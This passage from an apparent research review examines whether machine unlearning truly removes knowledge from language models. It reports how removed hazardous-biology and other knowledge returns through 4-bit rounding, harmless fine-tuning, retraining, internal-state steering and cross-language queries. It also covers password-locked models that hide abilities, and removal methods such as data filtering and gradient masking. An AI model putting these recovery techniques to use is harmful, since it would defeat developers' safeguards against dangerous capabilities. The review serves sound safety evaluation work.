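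The choice of comparison model matters just as much. Suppose again that restoring an ability in virology takes 1 million tokens. A model that has learned everything except virology might pick it up in 100 million, which gives an *r* of 0.01. A network with random weights would first have to learn to read and might need 10 billion, which lowers *r* to 0.0001 even though the unlearned model hasn't changed. A model that already knows a lot of related biology might need only 5 million, which gives an *r* of 0.2. The fairest comparison is with a model that has the same design and training data, except for whatever taught the ability, but hardly anyone can afford to train one when the model is large.

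Deeb and Roger's test partly avoids the need for a comparison model. Nobody could guess the second set of facts from the first, so a model that had never learned the second set would improve on it by almost nothing, however long it trained on the first. The denominator of the ratio is therefore effectively unlimited, and any substantial recovery shows that the knowledge was still in the weights.

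### Knowledge that a model can work out again

All of these definitions have problems when a model can reconstruct what it has lost. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned that an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, that a big, striped cat is a tiger, and that something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. If a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still has cats, and it still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras. A user can then write in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again.

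Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning" and point out that even retraining from scratch would not prevent it. Their paper is a conceptual argument with no experiments. The problem is more serious the less the user has to supply. If a model has lost someone's telephone number and the user types it into the prompt, the model has revealed nothing. But if the model can work out a dangerous procedure from ordinary chemistry and a short description of a goal, it provides most of the help.

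Bogen and colleagues describe cases in which the user supplies less. Suppose a company retrains a model without one person's medical records. The model may still have learned from many similar people, and a user who gives it that person's age and address could get an accurate guess about their health. They also discuss CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. The character appeared in its training data only in personal photographs, but the model can still generate pictures of him. Deciding what to leave out is also hard. A developer who removes every official image of Spiderman must still decide what to do about photographs of people in Spiderman costumes.

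Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested directly whether models can re-derive an algorithm they have been made to forget. They trained separate copies of three models, each with 4 to 12 billion weights, to forget each of 20 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths. On average, the copies revealed nothing about the chosen algorithm in 90 to 96 percent of test questions. The researchers then gave them programming problems that called for the missing algorithm, with time limits matched to its speed. The copies could run code and received feedback on failed attempts.

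Without hints, the models together recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms. Every model recovered Kadane's algorithm, a short method for finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, in more than 80 percent of attempts, but none ever recovered Strassen's method for multiplying matrices. When the prompt described the algorithm step by step, two of the models succeeded at least once with each of the 20 algorithms, and one of them, Gemma-4-12B, succeeded with Strassen's method in 88 percent of attempts.

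Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning does not guarantee full removal, so in some of these successes the model may have remembered part of the algorithm instead of inventing all of it. They therefore treat the recovery rate as a rough upper limit on what the models could have invented.

The failures are also hard to interpret. In a separate experiment, the researchers took models that had not been through unlearning and, without changing their weights, prevented them from writing an algorithm's name. Success fell by 23 percentage points on average, so a model can fail because it lacks a cue for knowledge it still has. Unlearning also sometimes damaged other abilities. After Gemma-4-12B unlearned the algorithm that reverses the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a step in some data compression, its score on a mathematics competition fell from 82 to 46 percent. The evidence from Strassen's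 method is clearer, because one of the smaller models scored almost the same in mathematics after unlearning and still never found the method without hints. All three models were small by the standards of 2026, and a more capable one would probably work out more of the unlearned algorithms.

Re-derivation also means that a model can meet a stronger definition without meeting a weaker one. A model that never trained on an algorithm but invents it when asked meets the strongest definition, which concerns the data that shaped the model, but fails the weakest, which concerns what the model can do. The relearning ratio does not help here, because the comparison model can also work out the answer without any training. Both amounts in the ratio are then zero, so *r* is undefined.

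A request to delete personal data may concern the model's history and, as Bogen and colleagues note, might have nothing to do with what the model can output. A developer who wants to stop a model from helping with weapons is concerned with its outputs, and would have to remove enough of the surrounding knowledge that the model could not re-derive what was deleted. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman to illustrate the possible damage. Removing everything about comic books, spiders, human figures and the colours red and blue might keep him out of a model's pictures, but it would ruin the model for much else. Shumailov and colleagues recommend also filtering prompts and answers, which restricts the use of an ability without removing it.

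## Evidence that restricted abilities remain

Researchers who test restricted models can usually recover at least part of the ability that the developers tried to remove, though the effort required varies widely. Some models regained lost knowledge when someone rounded their weights to save memory, while others needed retraining on closely related material. Rounding is the closest match to the accidents at Knight Capital and Inngest, because a company might do it for ordinary reasons without knowing that the model contains anything hidden. Someone who retrains a model on biology papers to restore hazardous biology knowledge does so deliberately.

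### Early experiments, 2023–2024

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small networks whose abilities they knew exactly. In one task, they took a network that could already count how often one letter appeared in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the training data, the second letter always appeared a fixed number of times more than the first. If the difference was three, for example, the network could get every answer right by counting the first letter as before and adding three. Networks fine-tuned on such data tended to learn something similar.

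The researchers called the small addition a "wrapper". Removing a few weights or neurons often made the network use its old ability again, and further training on some of the original data revived the ability within a few steps. Language models trained on a collection of simple stories gave similar results. Jain and colleagues warned that someone could accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper by fine-tuning the model for an unrelated task.

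The conditions favoured finding wrappers because the researchers had planted the shortcut in the data. The experiments showed that fine-tuning can leave an ability intact, but not how often this happens in a large model trained on ordinary text.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid abilities in larger models, with about 7 billion weights. They trained each model to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without the password, and measured how much of the hidden performance returned.

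Training on a single good answer often restored most of the restricted ability in programming and mathematics. Restoring it on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge took a few hundred answers, probably because a model can learn much less from one letter than from a whole worked solution. Training on good answers in one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password.

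Fine-tuning on a subject outside the locked set did not work well. Rewarding correct answers without supplying examples restored most of the programming ability but much less of the mathematical ability, because the locked model solved so few math problems that there was little to reward.

The locks may have been easy to remove because the researchers added them after the models' original training. In a toy task, they compared very small models that learned the lock during original training with others that learned it afterwards. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but they did eventually unlock.

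### Teaching an ability or revealing it

A test that retrains a model may teach the ability it is supposed to detect. If a model answers virology questions after training on virology papers, it may have learned the answers from the papers. Greenblatt and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they had built the hidden abilities into their models and could confirm them with the password. One training example is also too little to teach a model to program. But when a model has been through unlearning, the tester does not know in advance which abilities remain.

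Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others. They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The facts included the dates of twentieth-century events and answers to the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge, with overlapping questions removed. In each run they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others.

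The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was at least 88 percent for facts from the model's original training. This ratio slightly overstates recovery because both accuracies include lucky guesses. For example, if the original model scores 70 percent on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent means the unlearned model scores about 62 percent. Its advantage over guessing is then about 81 percent of the original model's.

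Two further experiments by Deeb and Roger support the method. In the first, they retrained a model on four-fifths of a list of invented people and birthdays that it had never seen. Its best score on the remaining fifth was 31.2 percent, so the retraining taught it very little about them. In the second, they made sure the facts stayed in the model by training only the first half of its layers on invented birthdays, then applying unlearning only to the second half. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the birthdays from 98 to 35 percent, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83 percent.

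A low recovery rate would be weaker evidence than a high one. Deeb and Roger point out that if a model hid each fact in a different place, uncovering some facts might not uncover the rest.

### Rounding the weights

Developers often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer digits so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this could undo unlearning without any training. They took models fine-tuned on BBC news articles or Harry Potter novels and applied unlearning methods meant to remove some of that text while preserving the models' other abilities. On average, the unlearned models retained 21 percent of the knowledge they should have lost, but 83 percent after quantization to 4 bits per weight.

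One test scored how closely a model could continue a Harry Potter passage word for word. One unlearning method lowered the score from 99.8 to 13.0, and 4-bit rounding then raised it to 75.6. The same rounding lowered the original model's score to 85.3, so after rounding, the unlearned model scored about 89 percent as high as the original.

The explanation is simple arithmetic. In the basic method, the computer chooses a step size and moves each weight to the nearest multiple of it:

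step = largest weight ÷ 2^(number of bits − 1)

If the largest weight in a group is 200, the step is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.56 with 8 bits. Now suppose that unlearning changes one of the weights from 30 to 33:

| Precision | Weight before unlearning | Weight after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 30 | 33 |
| 8 bits | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| 4 bits | 25 | 25 |

Unlearning methods make only small changes to a model's weights, to avoid damaging the rest of the model, so rounding the weights to 4 bits erases nearly all of these changes. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that over 99.9 percent of weights rounded to the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning. Much like a software rollback, the rounding restores something close to the version before unlearning.

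Basic rounding uses no text, so it cannot teach a model anything. Zhang and colleagues also rounded a model that had been fine-tuned in the same way but without the Harry Potter novels. Its score for continuing the passages was 14.3 before rounding and 13.6 after.

Rounding to 8 bits changed little in their experiments, and *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports the same for Llama 2 7B. However, *QUAIL* reports considerable recovery at 8 bits in some configurations.

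Some newer unlearning methods withstand rounding better. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent return of knowledge at either 8 or 4 bits, although 4-bit rounding reduced the models' general ability somewhat. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised the score for knowledge of forgotten news articles by 9.4 points to 28.8 but lowered the score for forgotten books. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports only that its method reduces recovery.

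These favourable results come from papers that introduce the methods they test, so independent tests would be useful. The results are plausible, because a change large enough to cross a rounding boundary should survive rounding. The evidence of recovery at 4 bits is strong for the older methods, since Zhang and colleagues found it with three ways of rounding and later groups reproduced it. A developer can check for recovery with little effort before releasing a model, by rounding a copy and repeating the tests.

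### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Companies routinely fine-tune published models on their own documents, and this too can revive forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* examined which kinds of harmless data have this effect. The researchers took a version of Llama 2 7B that had learned about the 200 fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark and made it forget ten of them. They then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless datasets and asked it for the forgotten authors' full names.

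One dataset contained other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same phrasing as the test. The dataset with matching phrasing was much better at restoring the forgotten names, although it contained none of them. In one comparison, it restored names after a few training steps, while the questions about the forgotten authors restored none, even though they included the names.

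The likely reason is that the test answers all began with similar words, such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning had suppressed this opening more than the name that followed it. Fine-tuning on similar sentences restored the opening, and the model then produced the name as well. When the researchers rephrased the questions in many ways before unlearning, the model had to suppress the names themselves. After enough of this unlearning, the names did not return.

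Results from an earlier benchmark, BLUR, suggested that data on the same topic was most effective. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* points out that BLUR's datasets differed in size, so some models received more training than others. With equal training, most of the advantage disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin filler text, worked about as well as text about Harry Potter. A company that screened its training data for forbidden topics would not catch this filler.

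*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible theoretical explanation. Unlearning may leave intact the model's tendency to produce the forgotten answers, and harmless text can strengthen this tendency if its effect on the weights is similar enough. The theory covers only knowledge that a model acquired through fine-tuning.

Evidence on knowledge from a model's original training is more limited. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 ways of recovering hazardous biology knowledge from 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had unlearned it, 64 made for the study and one from another group. Two of the methods, fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles and pruning (deleting the less important weights), resembled routine maintenance. Models that regained more knowledge after these changes also tended to reveal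 more in response to specially written prompts. Retraining on biology papers recovered much more knowledge than either change.

One newer method did well on the same kind of knowledge. *RepSelect* (2026) describes fine-tuning an unlearned Llama 3.1 8B on 282 documents, either ordinary biology texts or unrelated Wikipedia articles. Neither the fine-tuning nor rounding raised the probability of correct answers by more than 0.1 points.

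Harmless fine-tuning can therefore restore forgotten material, but it is less certain to do so than 4-bit rounding. In the clearest experiments, the researchers chose data to match the forgotten sentences, whereas a company's own data would match only by chance. That chance may not be small, since many chatbot training datasets repeat a fixed question format.

### Deliberate retraining

Che and colleagues' strongest results came from fine-tuning on biology papers. The table gives scores on WMDP's biology questions for four of the eight unlearning methods they tried. Guessing would score 25 percent. The last column is a rating of the model's ordinary conversation after unlearning.

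| Model | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best modification | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

The original model scored 70 percent without any attack. Each fine-tuning run used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, withstood nearly all of these runs, but the resulting model could barely hold a conversation.

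Some of this recovery could be new learning, because the training material was about biology, but that is unlikely to explain most of it. A single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, and none of the models in the table finished more than a point above the original model's unassisted score. Recovery after so little training implies a very low relearning ratio, although Che and colleagues did not measure how much training it would take to teach a comparable model from scratch.

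Modifying a model can also help evaluators who worry only about prompts. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own prompt attacks, which it kept secret from the people who had built the unlearned models, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might achieve, at least for models derived from Llama 3 8B, the only kind in the study. The approach also worked on models that other groups had trained to refuse harmful requests.

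Fine-tuning can also teach a model new material, which is a bigger problem in the relearning tests in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026). They used unlearning methods to make Llama 2 7B forget a set of news articles, then fine-tuned it on a few of the same articles. One method had cut the score for word-for-word recall from 56.3 to 0.3, and 75 training steps brought it back to 41.5. With two other methods, the scores after retraining were 73.2 and 78.9, well above the original model's 56.3, so some of this must be new learning.

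### Recovery from internal states

In their main experiment, Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for forgotten answers inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, then converts the final internal state into a score for every possible next word. If moving the state in some direction adds the same amount to every score, the probabilities of the words do not change, so the state can carry information along that direction without affecting the output.

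The researchers looked for such information by training a separate decoder for each layer to write out the answer from that layer's internal state. Asked what year the presenter Paul O'Grady had hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, an unlearned model answered 2004, but a decoder reading one of its later layers gave the correct answer, 2005. On all three benchmarks, including one on hazardous biology, decoders recovered more information than the models' outputs revealed.

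The decoders were trained on 80 percent of the forgotten questions and tested on the other 20 percent. There are 20 questions about each fictitious author, so a decoder could have learned something about an author from a training question and used it on a test question. Training the same decoders on a model that never learned the facts would show how large this effect is. Without that comparison, the exact amount of hidden knowledge is uncertain, although the gap between layers and outputs appeared with several unlearning methods.

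In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) recovered forgotten facts without training on them. They translated the TOFU questions into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and used Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained each model on facts about all 200 authors in TOFU, then trained it to respond that it did not know the answers to questions about two of them.

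The early and middle layers changed little after unlearning. Most of the change was in the later layers, which turn a general representation into words of a particular language. To see whether this change could be reversed, the researchers made another model forget a different group of authors and averaged the changes in its internal states to get a direction of forgetting. They then shifted the first unlearned model's internal states in the opposite direction as it answered questions. This recovered about 50 percent of the forgotten knowledge in Qwen and 90 percent in Gemma, while random shifts of the same size recovered much less. A direction calculated from English questions alone also worked in the other languages, particularly Chinese.

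The direction came from other authors and could not have supplied the missing facts, so the experiment is good evidence that the facts were still in the model. The percentages are upper limits, because the researchers chose the strength of the push that recovered the most. The method is of little use to an outsider because it requires a copy of the model from before unlearning, and anyone who has that copy can ask it the questions directly.

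Asking a question in a different language can also get around unlearning, and an ordinary user might do this without meaning to. When Qwen learned the facts in English and unlearned them in Chinese, its score on English questions fell only about 7 points from 93.

### Facts that a model learned only briefly

In benchmarks such as TOFU, researchers briefly fine-tune a model on invented facts, then try to remove them. A real model usually learns dangerous knowledge during its original training, where related information may have appeared thousands of times in different forms.

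Deeb and Roger's recovery rate for invented birthdays taught by fine-tuning was below 35 percent with two of the three unlearning methods, far lower than for facts from original training. Guessing alone would give a rate of at least 25 percent for a model that had learned nearly all the birthdays and then lost every trace of them, so these two methods may have removed most of what the model had learned. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. They tested only one set of invented facts, but the result suggests that benchmarks built on such facts can make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

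Brief training can also bias a test in the opposite direction. The password locks that Greenblatt and colleagues added by fine-tuning were easier to remove than those that small models had learned from the start. Abilities and restrictions may both be easy to remove if they were trained only briefly, so it matters which one a study added late.

The table compares the main experiments on both possible sources of error.

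| Experiment | Where the model learned the material | Could the test have taught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues: a few good answers | Mostly original training | Hardly, when one answer was enough |
| Deeb and Roger: retraining on other facts | Original training, except for the birthdays | No |
| Zhang and colleagues: 4-bit rounding | Mostly fine-tuning | No |
| Che and colleagues: retraining on biology papers | Original training | To a small extent |
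| *Rethinking Benign Relearning*: similar sentences | Fine-tuning | No |
| Xiang and colleagues: reversing the direction of forgetting | Fine-tuning | No |
| Reisizadeh and colleagues: retraining on some of the same articles | Mostly fine-tuning | Yes |

For knowledge from original training, the strongest evidence of recovery comes from deliberate retraining. Two groups using different tests recovered most of what several unlearning methods had hidden. The best evidence of accidental recovery involves material that models had learned by fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues did see unlearning fail after rounding on RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, but *KUDA* and *RepSelect* found little or no recovery of hazardous knowledge after rounding. None of the models in the table has more than about 9 billion weights, and it is unknown whether much larger ones would behave the same way.

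## Methods meant to remove an ability

The unlearning methods in those experiments all adjusted a finished model that had already learned the material. Developers can also act earlier, by leaving the material out of the training data or controlling which weights learn it. With a finished model, they can try to move the knowledge into parts that they then delete, or train a replacement only on the restricted model's outputs. Most of these methods withstand fine-tuning better than ordinary unlearning does, but they require more resources, and a model that resists relearning has not always lost more knowledge.

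### Leaving material out of the training data

Most of what a language model knows comes from pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. If developers remove a subject from that text, the finished model should have no knowledge of it to restore. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on the subject of hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance*.

Their filter began with a list of key terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. More than 90 percent of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small classifier could then sort the rest into hazardous material and ordinary biology. For the main stage of training, the researchers discarded every document with two or more of the terms, about 8 percent of the total, because they preferred removing too much to removing too little. They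 used the classifier only in one version of a shorter final stage. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation for training.

The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP's biology questions, but first had to make the test harder to game, because choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent. In one stricter version, the model had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

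The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the hazardous documents. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added to finished models had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise their scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal states on harmful topics. Other researchers challenged the resistance of filtered models in October 2026, as the next section describes.

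A filtered model has had almost no training on the subject, much like the comparison model in the relearning ratio. Its ratio is therefore near 1 almost by definition, and the 300 million tokens indicate how hard the subject is to teach. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much training. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. The researchers expect good training material to be the greater obstacle, because the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce.

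A filter can keep a model from learning facts, but the model can still use them if they appear in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the summary of a particular biology paper. With the summary in the prompt, the filtered models did well. Shumailov and colleagues had predicted this weakness even for perfect deletion. Adding circuit breaking prevented the models from using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The danger is smaller when the attacker could simply read the paper.

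Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing behaviour. Other groups had removed toxic text from training data, but their models were not consistently harder to make toxic afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs no specialised knowledge to be abusive, whereas the details of a laboratory technique appear in few documents. To go further than filtering, they also trained their models on false biology, but this often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because even false text about biology taught them to recognise plausible answers.

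The main practical difficulty is deciding what to remove. According to Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* can catch 98 percent of hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering individual words and phrases struck a better balance between removing hazardous material and keeping harmless text than discarding whole documents did. They also found that the advantage of filtering grew with the size of the model. They still call filtering a "blunt instrument", because their classifier looks for text related to a dangerous subject, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model more dangerous.

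### Training against a subject

Filtering the training data gives a model fewer chances to learn a subject but does not push the model away from it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used some of the discarded documents to do that. They pretrained models with up to 1 billion weights on educational web pages, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They ranked the pages by medical content with a classifier and removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up a fifth of the text.

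After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on the most medical quarter of the removed text, with the usual minus sign in the update changed to a plus:

new weight = old weight + (larger step size × slope of the error)

Each of these suppression steps makes the model slightly worse at predicting medical text, and the ordinary steps in between repair most of the damage to its predictions on other subjects. The extra steps increase computation by about 2 percent and memory use by roughly a third to a half.

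To measure resistance, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed database until it predicted such papers as well as a model pretrained without any filter. The table shows how many tokens this took.

| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.47 million tokens | 4.1 |
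| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 13.5 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20.4 |

At the largest size, filtering individual words required 0.23 million tokens, and applying RMU to the filtered model required 0.15 million. RMU is an unlearning method that misdirects a model's internal states on a chosen topic. Suppression hardly changed how well the model predicted general text. It somewhat worsened performance on biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep, but less than either alternative did.

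Compared with the filtered model, the largest suppressed model has a relearning ratio of about 20. A ratio above 1 means that medicine has become harder to learn, not that more medical knowledge has been removed. Filtering had already removed most of the medical text, so suppression had little left to delete, although it may have removed some of what the model still learned from other pages.

Two of the researchers' results support this caution. When they tested the fine-tuned models on medical questions instead of PubMed text, the suppressed models kept their advantage over ordinary filtering but lost it over word-level filtering by the end of the attack. In another variant, the ordinary and suppression steps shared the running averages that the training algorithm uses to adjust its steps. This made the model look far worse at medicine before fine-tuning, but nearly all of the extra damage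 disappeared within the first few fine-tuning steps.

Undoing the suppression also took few tokens in absolute terms. The largest model needed 2.09 million, about 0.01 percent of the number used in its pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi say their goal is to make a subject harder to learn, and their results indicate that the method does this, at least for medicine in fairly small models.

### Confining an ability to chosen weights

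Filtering and suppression both leave the model without the ability from the start. Another approach lets the model learn the ability, but only in weights that the developers have set aside, so that they can delete those weights afterwards. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, did this by masking the updates during training. In its simplest form, the training program multiplies each update by a mask of 0 or 1:

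new weight = old weight − (mask × step size × slope of the error)

The developers choose the mask for each kind of text. Training on that text updates a weight as usual if its mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged if its mask is 0, even if changing it would have helped.

Shilov and colleagues refined the idea into selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of every layer for the subject they want to remove. If the subject is biology, training works like this:

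```
TEXT                   WEIGHTS IN USE     WEIGHTS THAT LEARN
labelled biology   ->  all            ->  biology weights only
labelled other     ->  general only   ->  general weights only
no label           ->  all            ->  all

after training: set the biology weights to zero
```

Switching off the biology weights during training on some of the other text prepares the general weights to work alone after the deletion. Unlabelled text may contain biology and can change any weight, but in practice much of that biology still ends up in the biology weights. Once those weights have learned to predict biology from the labelled examples, they also improve predictions on unlabelled biology, which leaves less error for the general weights to correct. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

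They saw an example of this when they confined what a model learned from the word "California" to a single number in its internal states. That number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not singled out those words. Shilov and colleagues later measured how much gets past the mask. They trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, with 144 million tokens of Spanish hidden in the unlabelled text. After they deleted the Spanish weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 percent of the hidden amount. If they had used a filter instead, the model would have kept everything it learned from the Spanish that the filter missed.

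The main experiment used a model with 254 million weights and the text of English Wikipedia, 3.7 percent of which was biology. The researchers fine-tuned several versions of the model on a mixture of biology and other articles until each predicted biology text as well as a normally trained model did. The relearning ratio in the last column uses the strictly filtered model as its baseline.

| Version | Biology tokens needed | *r* |
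|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after normal training | 13 million | 0.14 |
| Filter for biology only | 85 million | 0.92 |
| Filter for biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million | 1 |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | 1 |

This is good evidence of removal in the sense used here, since deleting the reserved weights left the model with no head start over one trained on almost no biology. The method also preserved more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strict filter did, though the model needed a modest 5 to 6 percent more computation to reach the same general performance.

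The masked model was slightly worse at general text, which could have slightly slowed its relearning. Shilov and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when general performance matched the masked model's. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the masked model relearned at about the same rate as a model filtered for biology only. They measured only how well the models predicted text, because models this small cannot answer WMDP questions. They expect the method, like filtering, to be vulnerable to information supplied in the prompt.

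Deletion was less precise in the original experiments. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion weights and confined what it learned from 20 virology words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a reserved set of weights. Deleting those weights at first harmed the model's performance on general text even more than on hazardous biology text. The researchers then briefly retrained the model on general text to repair it, and retrained it on two hazardous examples. Its error was still 0.18 higher on the biology text but only 0.03 higher on general text. The effect remained when they left the 20 words out of the measurement, so the model had lost more than its knowledge of those words.

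*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the most developed version so far. They widened every layer with a separate small module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. In a model with 800 million weights, deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on that subject, and the model resisted malicious fine-tuning about as well as one trained on filtered data. The method remained comparable to data filtering in models with up to 5 billion weights. Because the modules are independent, a single training run gives 16 combinations. A developer could offer virology to a vetted laboratory and leave it out for everyone else.

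The researchers also tried a simpler method, which did equally well in the main test. They pretrained a model on filtered data and then taught it each subject in a detachable set of extra weights. This method worked less well when they attached several sets at once or when half of the training data had no labels. With those labels missing, the built-in modules also beat filtering.

These modules are the closest thing in a language model to separate code that a programmer can delete. However, training only encourages the separation, and the general weights may still learn some of the subject from other text. After deletion, larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than smaller ones, although they fell further behind normal models of their own size. As of July 2026, Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, had not used the method in its production models. Roland and colleagues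 had not yet worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions.

### Moving knowledge into removable experts

Masking during pretraining doesn't help a developer who already has a finished model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to finished mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. One of their three models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers and selects eight at a time.

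The method, called REX, has three main steps:

1. In every layer, the researchers find the eight experts that the router selects much more often for hazardous text than for general text. They add a copy of each and weaken the original.
2. They continue training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the copies, and general text changes only the original experts while the copies are off. The router learns to send hazardous text to the copies.
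3. They delete the copies and apply a light round of RMU to what remains.

Step 2 has to do more than masking does during pretraining, because the original experts already contain hazardous knowledge. Training them on general text alone only partly removes it. The table tracks the Qwen model's scores through the process on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing would score 25 percent, and on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects.

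| Version of the Qwen model | Hazardous biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Copies deleted, before RMU | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| Copies deleted, after RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| The same model after ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| Fine-tuned with the copies attached, which the researchers then deleted | 42.8% | 78.7% |
| RMU alone, no copies | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| RMU alone, after ordinary fine-tuning | 78.8% | 82.0% |

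The copies did contain hazardous knowledge. Attaching them to the finished public model raised its score from 32.4 to 80.8 percent. In another of the three models, Intern-S2, deleting the copies lowered the score from 79.4 to 64.3 percent, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts barely changed it.

Jin and colleagues emphasise the score of 42.8 percent after fine-tuning, far below the result for RMU alone. But they obtained it by fine-tuning the model with the copies attached and then deleting the copies, so that anything hazardous the model relearned went mostly into them. This method helps a developer who wants to finish training a model before releasing it. Someone who downloads the released model does not have the copies, so their fine-tuning can only change the weights that remain.

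The researchers tested that case too, and the score rose to 63.0 percent, almost exactly what it had been before the RMU step. Intern-S2 also returned to its earlier level, scoring 64.6 percent compared with 64.3 before RMU. In these two models, fine-tuning seems to have undone the suppression but not the deletion. For Qwen, the lasting loss is about a third of the original model's advantage over guessing. The third model, Gemma 4, recovered less, rising from 33.6 to 55.7 percent, compared with 70.2 before RMU.

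The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science material removed. An attacker would train on hazardous biology instead, and could probably recover more of the knowledge. REX therefore moves some of the knowledge into a removable part of the model, but the released model's low biology score depends heavily on RMU. The cybersecurity results were better. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the released Qwen model's cybersecurity score only from 28.2 to 35.9 percent, compared with 57.6 percent for the original model.

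General ability fell by a few points. Over half of the loss on the biology versions was in ten biology and health subjects that make up only 15 percent of MMLU, so the average might understate how much the loss matters to a hospital.

### Rebuilding a model from its outputs

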